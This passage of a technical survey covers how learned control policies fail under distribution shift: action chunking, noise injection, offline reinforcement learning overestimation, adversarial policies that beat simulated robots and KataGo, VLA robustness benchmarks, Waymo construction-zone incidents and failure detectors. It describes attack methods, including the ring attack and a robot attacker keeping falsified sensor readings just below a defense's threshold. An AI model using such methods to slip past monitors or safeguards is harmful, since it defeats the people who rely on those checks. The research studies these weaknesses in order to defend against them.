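The earlier system x' = 0.9x + u shows why. Suppose a policy again responds to a deviation x with u = 0.2x, but predicts its later actions as if the deviation halved at every step. Its predicted actions are 0.2x, 0.1x, 0.05x and so on. If it executes only the first and then predicts again, the deviation grows by 10% per step as before. If it executes ten, the wrong actions fade while the system keeps damping, and the deviation at the end of the chunk is about 0.52x. After five such chunks, or 50 steps, about 4% of the original deviation is left. With chunks of three actions, the deviation would still grow by 3% per chunk,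 but with four it would shrink.

Predicting ten actions thus gives no protection unless the policy also executes them. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool. They trained policies on 100 runs of a deterministic expert, with the full state as input. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate, whereas the number of actions predicted had little effect.

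Many robot arms meet the first condition because they have a second controller. The policy outputs a target position for the hand, and this fast conventional controller drives the joints towards it. The policy therefore steers the arm and controller as a combined system, which damps disturbances. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking failed badly. An unstable system also amplifies errors in open loop, and a longer chunk gives them more time to grow.

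### Adding noise to the expert's actions

For unstable systems, the 2ᵀ theorem rules out every method that relies on the expert's ordinary runs, so the data have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues had already shown that if the demonstrations spread smoothly over a region of states instead of following a thin path, a smooth cloned policy's error grows at most in proportion to the horizon, even in a system that only the expert keeps stable.

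Zhang and colleagues obtain this spread with noise injection. While the expert performs the task, a program adds a random disturbance of size up to σ to each action before it reaches the machine. The recorded action is the one the expert intended. Because the disturbances push the system off its normal path, the data include the expert's corrections. Pomerleau shifted camera images for the same purpose, but with noise injection the expert supplies the corrections.

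Suppose x' = 1.2x + u, which is unstable, and the expert uses u = −0.7x, so that deviations halve at each step. Without noise, x stays at 0 and the data contain no information about the factor −0.7. With disturbances of up to 0.1, x moves up to 0.2 from zero, and a learner can estimate the factor from the recorded actions. The estimate need not be accurate, since any factor between −2.2 and −0.2 stabilizes the system.

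The method collects data once, without running the learned policy. This is enough because the policy's errors and the noise both enter the system through the actions, so they push the state in the same directions. The noise also spreads the data most widely in the directions in which errors would grow fastest. If the dynamics and the policies are smooth and the expert keeps the system stable, the learned policy's error when it runs is at most on the order of T/σ² times the training error.

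That bound applies to an equal mixture of noisy and ordinary runs. Noise makes a nonlinear system drift away from the expert's normal path, so a policy that learns only from noisy runs can still have an error on the order of σ⁴, however accurately it fits them. With ordinary runs in the mixture, σ can be as large as the smoothness of the system allows.

In HalfCheetah and in Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, noise injection did about as well as DAgger. A noise level of σ = 1 in HalfCheetah changed each of the six motor commands by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. At this level, policies still improved when trained on the intended actions but failed badly when trained on the noisy ones. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be undesirable for very dexterous robots.

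### Why executing longer sequences helps real robots

Robot designers adopted action chunking before anyone had proved a theorem about it, and they gave several explanations for its success. The most common is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation against one based on memory.

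Most robot policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames, while a person demonstrating a task remembers more. A demonstrator who pauses for ten frames before inserting a part knows how long the pause has lasted, but the frames all look alike. A policy that sees only two frames cannot distinguish the start of the pause from the end and may wait until time runs out. It gets past the pause if it executes a chunk of actions that covers the whole pause.

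Zeng and colleagues compared human demonstrations with ones from automated experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe. The four simulated tasks were screwing on a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and completing several kitchen chores. Policies trained on human data did best when they executed an intermediate number of actions per observation, while those trained on data from the automated experts did best with just one. In the table-leg task, adding hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the automated expert made longer action sequences useful again.

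Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding errors directly, in the table-leg task only. If such errors were the main reason long action sequences work better, reducing them should have shifted the best length towards one. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the automated expert without hidden behavior did best with four actions at a time, which fits Zhang and colleagues' account. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best length only slightly. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, in which the expert takes over before a failure, shifted it slightly for the expert without hidden behavior and not noticeably for the one with it. Noise injection raised some success rates but did not clearly change the best length. Zeng and colleagues don't consider the noise experiment a clean test, because the noise also changed how much the policy could infer about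 the expert's intentions.

They conclude that compounding errors matter, but that hidden memory has a much stronger influence once there is a moderate amount of data. If so, giving the policy more past frames should make long action sequences unnecessary. In one test, a real robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. Executing eight actions at a time instead of two raised success from 50% to 75% when the policy saw two frames, but lowered it from 90% to 60% when it saw eight. The pattern was the same for slipping a piece of paper into a small bag. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the 95% confidence intervals for the best results with eight frames (90%) and two frames (75%) overlap. In simulation, with 1,000 demonstrations and 500 trials per setting, the best policy with a long memory and short sequences succeeded in 93.2% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the best policy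 with two frames.

The tool-hanging result doesn't fit this explanation easily, because its expert was deterministic and the policy received the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small dataset made compounding errors unusually important. They also note that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only its successful runs could have made its behavior look as if it depended on hidden information.

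Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, reached a partly similar conclusion by a different method. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, they predicted a person's action most accurately from the observation ten steps earlier. They therefore tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an old observation. These policies matched or exceeded the success rate of chunking without fixing a sequence of actions in advance.

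Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunking reduces compounding errors, but they found that in many settings a delay alone reduces them enough. The system x' = 0.9x + u gives an example. Suppose the policy with the halving predictions always takes the third action of the sequence it predicted two steps earlier. Its response is then only 0.05 times the deviation from two steps earlier, so the deviation shrinks by about 4.5% per step, even though the policy makes a new decision at every step. Lazzati and colleagues also found that the variety of delays within a chunk helps further, acting like an average over several policies.

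*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) examined how often robots meet the stability condition of Zhang and colleagues' theorem. It followed the effect of an error from individual states, both when the policy continued its chunk and when it made a new prediction. Errors clearly shrank in few states, and growth was common where the measurements could settle the rate. The rate also depended on how long the error was followed, since errors often grew at first and then levelled off. A single constant ρ for a whole task is therefore a considerable simplification. The study recommends training policies explicitly on deviations from which they have to recover, which is also the purpose of noise injection.

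### A plasma that escapes the learned controller

Xia, Li and Mou (2026), in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, found exponential error growth in a plasma control problem. Fusion reactors have to confine a plasma, a hot gas of charged particles, in which small disturbances can grow until confinement fails. The Vlasov–Poisson equations describe how the particles move in the electric field they create. In a one-dimensional version, an expert controller can apply an external field that exactly cancels the plasma's own. The particles then drift freely and mix, and the disturbance in the field decays exponentially. But the expert needs the full distribution of positions and velocities, which reactor sensors cannot measure, so Xia and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the expert from coarser measurements.

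The theorem concerns a plasma in which two waves can grow. The initial disturbance contains only the first, and the second never appears under the expert. A policy that cancels only the first wave and adds a constant push of size ε in the shape of the second has a cloning loss of ε², which can be made arbitrarily small. But the push starts the second wave, and because nothing cancels it, its field grows roughly like e^(0.257t), doubling every 2.7 units of time.

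This plasma is unstable without control, so the case is closer to the 2ᵀ theorem than to the one about stable systems. Xia and colleagues also constructed the policy by hand, so the theorem shows that a blow-up is possible despite a tiny cloning loss, but not whether training would produce such a policy.

They also bound the error of a policy whose actions stay close to the expert's on the states the policy itself reaches, which is what DAgger aims for. For a limited period, the electric field is then at most of order e^(−ct) + √ε(1 + t)⁹ for some constant c > 0. This bound grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, but the ninth power still grows quickly. With ε equal to one millionth and the leading constant equal to 1, the second term exceeds 1 before t = 2, so the bound guarantees very little for realistic errors.

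The simulations are better evidence. Each policy used the last 50 readings from four density sensors to set the external field. With behavior cloning on 400 expert runs, the electric energy eventually grew, and cloning on 1,200 runs only delayed the growth. A third policy was trained on the same 400 runs plus 800 from one round of DAgger, so it had as much data as the second. On average over ten test runs, it kept the energy much lower for much longer.

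## Optimizers and opponents that seek out a policy's errors

A cloned policy reaches unfamiliar states through small mistakes that the system or the policy's own feedback amplifies, without any search for the states where the policy is worst. Reinforcement learning does involve a search, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated reward tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. An opponent that trains against a fixed policy can also find that policy's errors.

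### The same data, a worse policy

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on stored records of earlier behavior, including a reward for each action. It runs no new trials, so it suits tasks where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. Unlike behavior cloning, it could in principle outperform whoever collected the data by combining the good parts of mediocre runs. Many existing algorithms already learned from stored records, so they seemed suitable for offline use.

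In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tested the DDPG algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two DDPG agents side by side for one million steps. The first controlled the robot and added its experience to a shared store. The second learned from the same store but never controlled the robot during training. In each of five trials, the second agent ended up performing far worse than the first, and its estimates of future reward were unstable or diverged.

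The offline agent also did badly when trained on a million steps from a DDPG agent that had acted with heavy random noise to cover many actions. When trained on a million steps from an expert, it soon began taking actions the expert never took, and it failed to learn the task.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) lists scores for a similar algorithm, SAC, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. Trained on expert data from three simulated robots, SAC scored −1.9, 0.7 and −0.3, while behavior cloning scored 107, 109 and 125.7. SAC did better on the first robot, HalfCheetah, when trained on data from random actions, scoring 30.5, probably because random behavior covers more of the possible actions than an expert's does.

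The failure also occurs when actions are discrete, not only in robots with continuous motor commands. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing offline algorithms did worse than the policy that collected the data on Atari games, where the actions are a few joystick moves.

### Why taking the maximum overestimates

These algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. For each record, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

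r + γ max Q(s', a'),

where r is the recorded reward, s' is the recorded next state, and the maximum runs over all actions a'. The state s' is in the data, but most of the actions a' are not. For those, Q is an extrapolation that no record ever checked. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

Suppose each state has 100 actions, all with a true value of 0, and the value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the 100 averages about 2.5. The target for the preceding state includes this overestimate, discounted by γ, and taking the maximum there adds another 2.5. The same happens at each earlier state. With γ = 0.99, the overestimate is about 24 after ten such steps and 158 after a hundred, and it approaches 250.

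Neural networks can do worse, because their errors are correlated. When training raises the estimate for a recorded action, it usually raises the estimates for similar, unrecorded actions too. Suppose every recorded step earns a reward of 1, so the true value is 100, but the network's estimate for some unrecorded action is always 5% higher than for the recorded one. Each update then replaces the estimate Q with 1 + 0.99 × 1.05 × Q. Starting from zero, the estimate reaches about 1,200 after 100 updates and 59,000 after 200, and it keeps growing without bound.

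A common safeguard against overestimation is to train several Q-functions and use the lowest of their estimates, but this can still leave very large errors. On one Hopper dataset, Kumar and colleagues found that the lower of two estimates was too high by 26 trillion. At a discount factor of 0.99, that error equals the value of receiving a reward of 260 billion at every step. With twenty Q-functions, the error was still 885,000.

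An agent that collects its own data corrects such errors. If it overrates an untried action, it tries the action, gets less reward than it predicted and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overrating can even help such an agent, because it leads the agent to explore. An offline agent can't test its estimates this way, so it can learn well only if its data already cover the alternative actions. On two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, 5,000 random steps covered enough for DDPG to learn the task.

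### Planning with a wrong model

The same thing happens to a planner that uses a learned model of the dynamics f. The planner tries many action sequences in the model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, but that prediction may be best only because the model is wrong. This is called model exploitation.

Suppose the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s can brake at 5 m/s², but its data contain only gentle braking, and the learned model wrongly predicts that full braking gives 8 m/s². A planner that minimizes travel time will start braking 25 m from the wall, the last point at which the model predicts the car can stop. The car needs 40 m, so it hits the wall at about 12 m/s. If the model had predicted 3 m/s² instead, the planner would have braked 67 m away, and the car would only have been slow. The optimizer favors actions whose reward the model overestimates and avoids those whose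 reward it underestimates.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) demonstrated the effect with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The researchers trained policies inside a model learned from recorded walking, and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the model was uncertain for lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). With a penalty weight of 0.5 or less, the policies collected high rewards in the model by exploiting its errors. With a weight of 1, the reward in the model rose steadily, uncertainty stayed under control, and progress in the model agreed well with performance in the final evaluation.

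### Restricting or penalizing unfamiliar actions

One of the two main remedies is to let the policy choose only among actions like those in the data. BCQ, an algorithm by Fujimoto and colleagues, does this with a generative model that learns to produce actions similar to the ones recorded in a given state. The policy draws ten of these actions, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value. The method would become behavior cloning with a single draw and no adjustment, and ordinary Q-learning with unlimited draws and adjustments.

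For a finite, deterministic system, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simple version of BCQ does at least as well as the data-collecting policy from any state in the data. In their experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat that policy in every task. When the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, BCQ did much better than the noisy expert. When the expert data had no random actions added, behavior cloning did best.

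The other remedy leaves all actions available but lowers the estimates for unfamiliar ones. *MOPO* (2020) does this with a learned model, by replacing the reward r with r − λu, where u estimates the model's error and λ is a weight. If u is a valid estimate, the resulting policy is about as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, the method of Kumar and colleagues, needs no model. It chooses Q to minimize

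α(E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_D[(Q(s, a) − y)²].

The last term is the usual training error, where y is the target and E_D is the average over the data. E_μ is the average over recorded states with actions drawn from μ, a distribution that favors actions with a high current Q. The first term lowers Q for the actions the search would currently pick and raises it for the actions in the data, and the weight α sets the strength of both effects.

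If Q could take any value for each state and action, an update would set it to y − α(μ/β − 1), where β is the share of the records in that state that contain the action. Suppose the records in a state contain two actions equally often, and μ takes the first 90% of the time. The update sets the first action's value 0.8α below y and the second's 0.8α above y. If the first action made up only 1% of the records, its value would be set 89α below y.

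Kumar and colleagues proved that, when α is large enough, the average Q under the learned policy is no higher than the policy's true value. The proof covers tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. In the Hopper tests, CQL's estimates were too low by 7 to 43. Its performance advantage was greatest on mixed data. With a blend of random and expert runs, it scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5 on the three robots, while cloning, which copies good and bad actions alike, scored 1.3, 0.7 and 10.1.

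### What caution costs

Kumar and colleagues also showed that CQL in effect maximizes estimated reward minus a penalty for differing from the policy that collected the data. If that policy was poor, the penalty holds the learned policy back. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random runs in the data grew. On one dataset for a robot hand that manipulates a pen, two versions of CQL scored about 40, while cloning scored 56.9.

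MOPO has a similar problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), it often fails to reach expert level even when the dataset includes expert behavior. In theory a well-tuned λ and accurate uncertainty estimates would prevent this, but neither is easy to get without trying the policy out.

Pessimistic methods also cannot make up for missing data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that their guarantee depends on how well the data cover the states and actions of the best policy. The data need not cover everything else, but if they leave out the good actions, a method that penalizes unfamiliar actions is unlikely to find them.

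Penalizing single actions is also not enough to keep the machine in familiar states. A familiar action can lead to a state where every available action is unfamiliar, just as coasting can take the car to a point where no amount of braking is enough. Kang and colleagues' Lyapunov density models address this by constraining the planner's whole trajectory.

The basic approach has changed little since. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists five major algorithms for controlling out-of-distribution actions, including BCQ and CQL, all from 2018 to 2021. *SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in value estimates as the main problem, and says most methods either stay close to the data or use pessimism. Newer work refines these ideas. For example, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the targets from actions whose values are less uncertain.

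Some researchers now question the goal of learning a policy offline and never updating it. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces conservatism, which it calls the field's dominant design principle, to this goal. It proposes treating the offline policy as a starting point for adaptation instead. However, *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) reports that performance usually drops sharply when an offline policy begins to train on its own new experience, because the distribution of the data changes.

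### Opponents that confuse a simulated robot

Another agent can also search for a policy's errors. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied contests between simulated robots. The policies they attacked, the victims, had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of its network, and it could influence what the victim observed only by moving its own body.

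In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86%, although it never stood up and only lay contorted on the ground. The runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary. The same change made the runner worse against the normal blocker, which then won 78%. So the adversary won by affecting what the runner observed rather than by blocking it.

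The adversary won much less often in a sumo contest between four-legged robots, where it controlled less of the victim's input. The opponent's joint positions make up 15 of the numbers that the victim observes in that contest, compared with 24 for humanoids.

To the victim, the opponent is part of the dynamics f, so a new opponent is an external shift. Gleave and colleagues tested whether unfamiliarity alone explained the losses. They recorded 128 activations of the victim's network during games with a normal opponent and fitted a probability density to them. Activations during games with the adversary were the least likely. But an opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely, and it won less than 1% of games in the runner and sumo contests. In a penalty shootout, however, random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of games.

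A density threshold would therefore have flagged both the random opponent and the adversary, though in most games only the adversary was dangerous. Most of the unfamiliar inputs did no harm, but the adversary had learned during training to produce the harmful ones.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's wins from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first originally had. The new adversary won differently, by tripping the runner while lying on the ground, so the further training may have removed the original confusion.

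### Go programs and their defenses

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play, but it lost to human amateurs.

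The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but even when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

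KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, a program and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which some had suspected of causing the weakness, with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

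| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defense, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defense, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. The variations look minor to people, who can defend against all of them about equally well, but a program that had learned to stop one often failed against another. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which another adversary got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no benefit and beat it in 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

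The defenses did make attacks require more computation. One adversary trained against the nine-round program won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, so faster ways of finding attacks might make this defense much stronger. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the underlying cause is self-play, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that neither side would choose.

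*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar contest over a simulated humanoid trying to reach a goal. The attackers can falsify sensor readings and inject motor commands, which gives them more power than Gleave and colleagues allowed. Without a defense, they disrupted 30 of 40 runs. When attackers and defenders took turns revising their methods, the robot reached its goal in 25 of 120 runs. The defenders fixed particular failures, and later attacks targeted the fixes. One kept its false sensor readings just below the level at which the defense would react.

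## Robot arms and driverless cars in changed surroundings

A learned policy can fail when its surroundings change, even if no opponent is searching for its errors. When someone moves a camera or road workers close a lane, the policy receives observations unlike those in its training data. Researchers have measured the effect of such changes mostly on simulated robot arms. Driverless cars also had a series of failures at freeway construction zones in 2026.

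### Policies that take instructions in words

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Many VLAs also receive the robot's joint positions. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. OpenVLA was trained on more than 970,000 robot recordings. It represents each number in a movement command as one of 256 levels and predicts these levels as a language model predicts words. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, instead turns random numbers into a sequence of movements, much as a diffusion policy does.

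This is still largely behavior cloning, with web data added in the hope of filling gaps in the robot data. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Colosseum V2* that the robot data remain comparatively limited. A model may therefore recognize a new object but still fail to handle it.

Many developers test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks. The best models succeed more than 95% of the time, but the test scenes closely resemble the training demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing one of seven things: the objects' layout, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures or the amount of image noise. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the models and changes.

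| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 |

Some of the camera changes were large, doubling the camera's distance or moving it up to 75° around the scene, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped because its view of the gripper and object stayed much the same. Three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs when only the outside camera was blacked out, but almost never when both were.

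Pairs of changes lowered success rates more than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of normal runs and 60% of runs under either of two changes alone. If the changes acted independently, each would multiply the success rate by two thirds, leaving 40% under both. OpenVLA-OFT's success rates under paired changes were consistently lower than predictions made this way.

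### Memorized positions and ignored instructions

Adding unfamiliar objects to the table barely affected five of the models, so they had learned to some extent which object mattered. But success dropped sharply when Fei and colleagues moved the target. The researchers conclude that the models had memorized where to reach instead of learning to find the object.

With the instruction left blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite of tasks that involve picking up different objects. Its success fell substantially only on the long tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero. A model told to pick up the butter picked up the alphabet soup, the target in the original task. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, a policy that ignores the instruction fits the data as well as one that follows it.

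Later results complicate this explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, added one irrelevant clause to an otherwise unchanged instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 0.5% of its normal level, although it kept about two thirds of its normal success rate when the instruction was ambiguous, reworded or misspelled. A model that ignored its instructions completely could not react this way. OpenVLA-OFT may depend on the format of its instructions without using much of their meaning. Chen and colleagues suggest examining formatting, attention and training coverage as possible reasons.

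Morgan and colleagues compared π0.5, the successor to π0, with ACT, a smaller model without web training. Even replacing the instruction with random words hardly affected ACT. On two-arm tasks, π0.5 lost 64% of its normal success when the instruction was reworded and 91% when it was replaced with random words. π0.5 evidently used the instruction, which also made it vulnerable to unfamiliar wording. Its normal success rate on those tasks averaged only 12.6%, so these losses are relative to a low baseline.

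### Scores a year later

More varied training data helps with the changes it includes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional runs with altered scenes, which raised its overall score on their benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the camera positions in the new data were only 5° from those in the test, so the model had already trained on similar views. The new data included no changed starting poses, and success with those rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

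By autumn 2026, other models had reached similar or higher scores. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% for a model that scores 99.0% on ordinary LIBERO, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for one that scores 96.8%. Neither model had extra training for the altered scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, about two points above π0.5. The weaknesses are largely the same as in 2025. The model in *ΔWAM* succeeded in 60.9% of runs with a changed camera. The model in *NF-VLA* (2026) succeeded in 53.8% of runs with a changed starting pose, compared with 96.9% under changed lighting. The benchmark is harder than a random sample of changes would be, because Fei and colleagues removed test cases that most of their models could solve.

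Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 22 kinds of disturbance, including delayed commands and faulty joint readings. They ran each disturbance at three strengths, making 93,800 runs including the undisturbed ones. The disturbances lowered the models' success rates from 79–97% to 40–63%. Covering part of the image did the most harm, cutting success to a third of its normal rate on average. Delaying commands by one, three or five steps lowered every model's success rate, and the five-step delay cut it to between 16% and 45% of its normal level.

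The best model, π0.5, scored 62.7% under disturbance, far below its almost 86% on LIBERO-Plus. Such scores therefore depend heavily on which disturbances a benchmark includes and how strong they are. The test setup also affects scores. UniVLA succeeded in 95.2% of the undisturbed runs reported by Fei and colleagues but only 79% of those run by Chen and colleagues, who gave every model the same time limit and execution settings.

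The benchmarks also differ on which disturbances do the most harm. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that noise in the robot's actions did the most damage, and attributed this to compounding error. Noise at 2.5% of the maximum allowed value reduced π0's success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% π0 failed completely. In Chen and colleagues' tests, disturbances to actions did less harm on average than disturbances to images, instructions or joint readings.

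### From simulation to real arms

Researchers can easily repeat a task thousands of times in a simulator with one thing changed, but simulators leave out some of what happens when a robot touches an object. Morgan and colleagues note that their simulator does not model soft objects, uncertain friction or surfaces that alternately stick and slip. A policy that works with a new camera position in simulation may still drop a real wet cup.

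One study compared simulation with a real arm on five tasks, running one ACT policy 20 times under each of seven conditions. Simulated success rates accounted for only about half of the variation in real ones (R² = 0.49). Simulation was better at predicting what share of its normal success rate the policy would keep under a given change, with an average error of 12.3 percentage points. The tests included changes to colors, lighting, object size and the instruction, but not changes to the camera or the starting pose, which caused the largest losses in LIBERO-Plus.

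Guo and colleagues tested π0 on a real arm under four kinds of disturbance, alongside their own version of it, which they had trained to withstand the most harmful small action errors and to give the same action when irrelevant details of the input changed. Their version's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher with 25 demonstrations and 30 points higher with 100, so the original π0 succeeded in at most about 34% and 70% of runs respectively. The problem therefore occurs on real arms as well as in simulation, and training can reduce it, at least for disturbances that developers anticipate.

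### Driverless cars in construction zones

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reported a series of failures to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents and recalled the software in 3,871 cars. It started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and all had new software by 29 June.

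Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the decision also followed a video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them. The California restriction will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

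The recall report attributes the defect to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A failure to recognize the zone could come from a lack of similar training examples, but wrong priorities could cause the same behavior even if the system recognized the scene. The report leaves open how much each contributed and does not mention training data, so it does not establish that these were out-of-distribution failures. It also predates the November incidents, so its explanation does not cover them.

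Despite these incidents, Waymo reports in its own published analyses that its cars have substantially fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. But that average mostly reflects ordinary conditions, so it is little evidence of how the cars behave in rare situations.

### Stopping when the situation is unfamiliar

A policy that cannot be trusted in every situation could stop or call for help when it is likely to fail. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a failure detector for VLAs that several later detectors build on. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes it as a separate model that takes the VLA's internal activations as input and predicts at every step whether the run will fail. The detector learns from earlier runs labeled as successes or failures. In principle, it can therefore distinguish unfamiliar situations that lead to failure from harmless ones, such as the randomly moving opponents that Gleave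 and colleagues studied.

The detector raises an alarm when its failure score crosses a threshold set by a statistical method called conformal prediction. In a simplified version, a developer records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the 95th as the threshold. Another successful run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of crossing it. The actual detectors use a threshold that changes during the run, because scores normally change as a run proceeds.

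This limits false alarms but not missed failures, and only when new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold with successful runs on training tasks, then tests the detector on new tasks, where the 5% limit no longer applies. *SAFECAST* tries to make detection more reliable under such shifts by changing the data used for training and for setting the threshold.

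An alarm can also be correct and too late, as it would be for the car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, prove a different kind of guarantee. Their method, SeqRejectron, needs an expert's recorded states and actions from a training environment. It also needs recordings of the expert's states, without the actions, from the new environment. For a car, these could be dashcam videos from another city. For policies that always choose the same action in the same state, it works as follows:

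1. The method finds all candidate policies that reproduce every recorded action, and selects one of them to control the machine.
2. It uses the recordings from the new environment to select a small set of the other candidates as validators.
3. The machine follows the chosen policy until any validator would choose a different action, and then stops.

The two rules from the first section agree on their three data points. If one controls the machine and the other is a validator, the machine stops at s = 10, where the rules differ widely, but also at s = 1.5, where the difference is small and might not matter.

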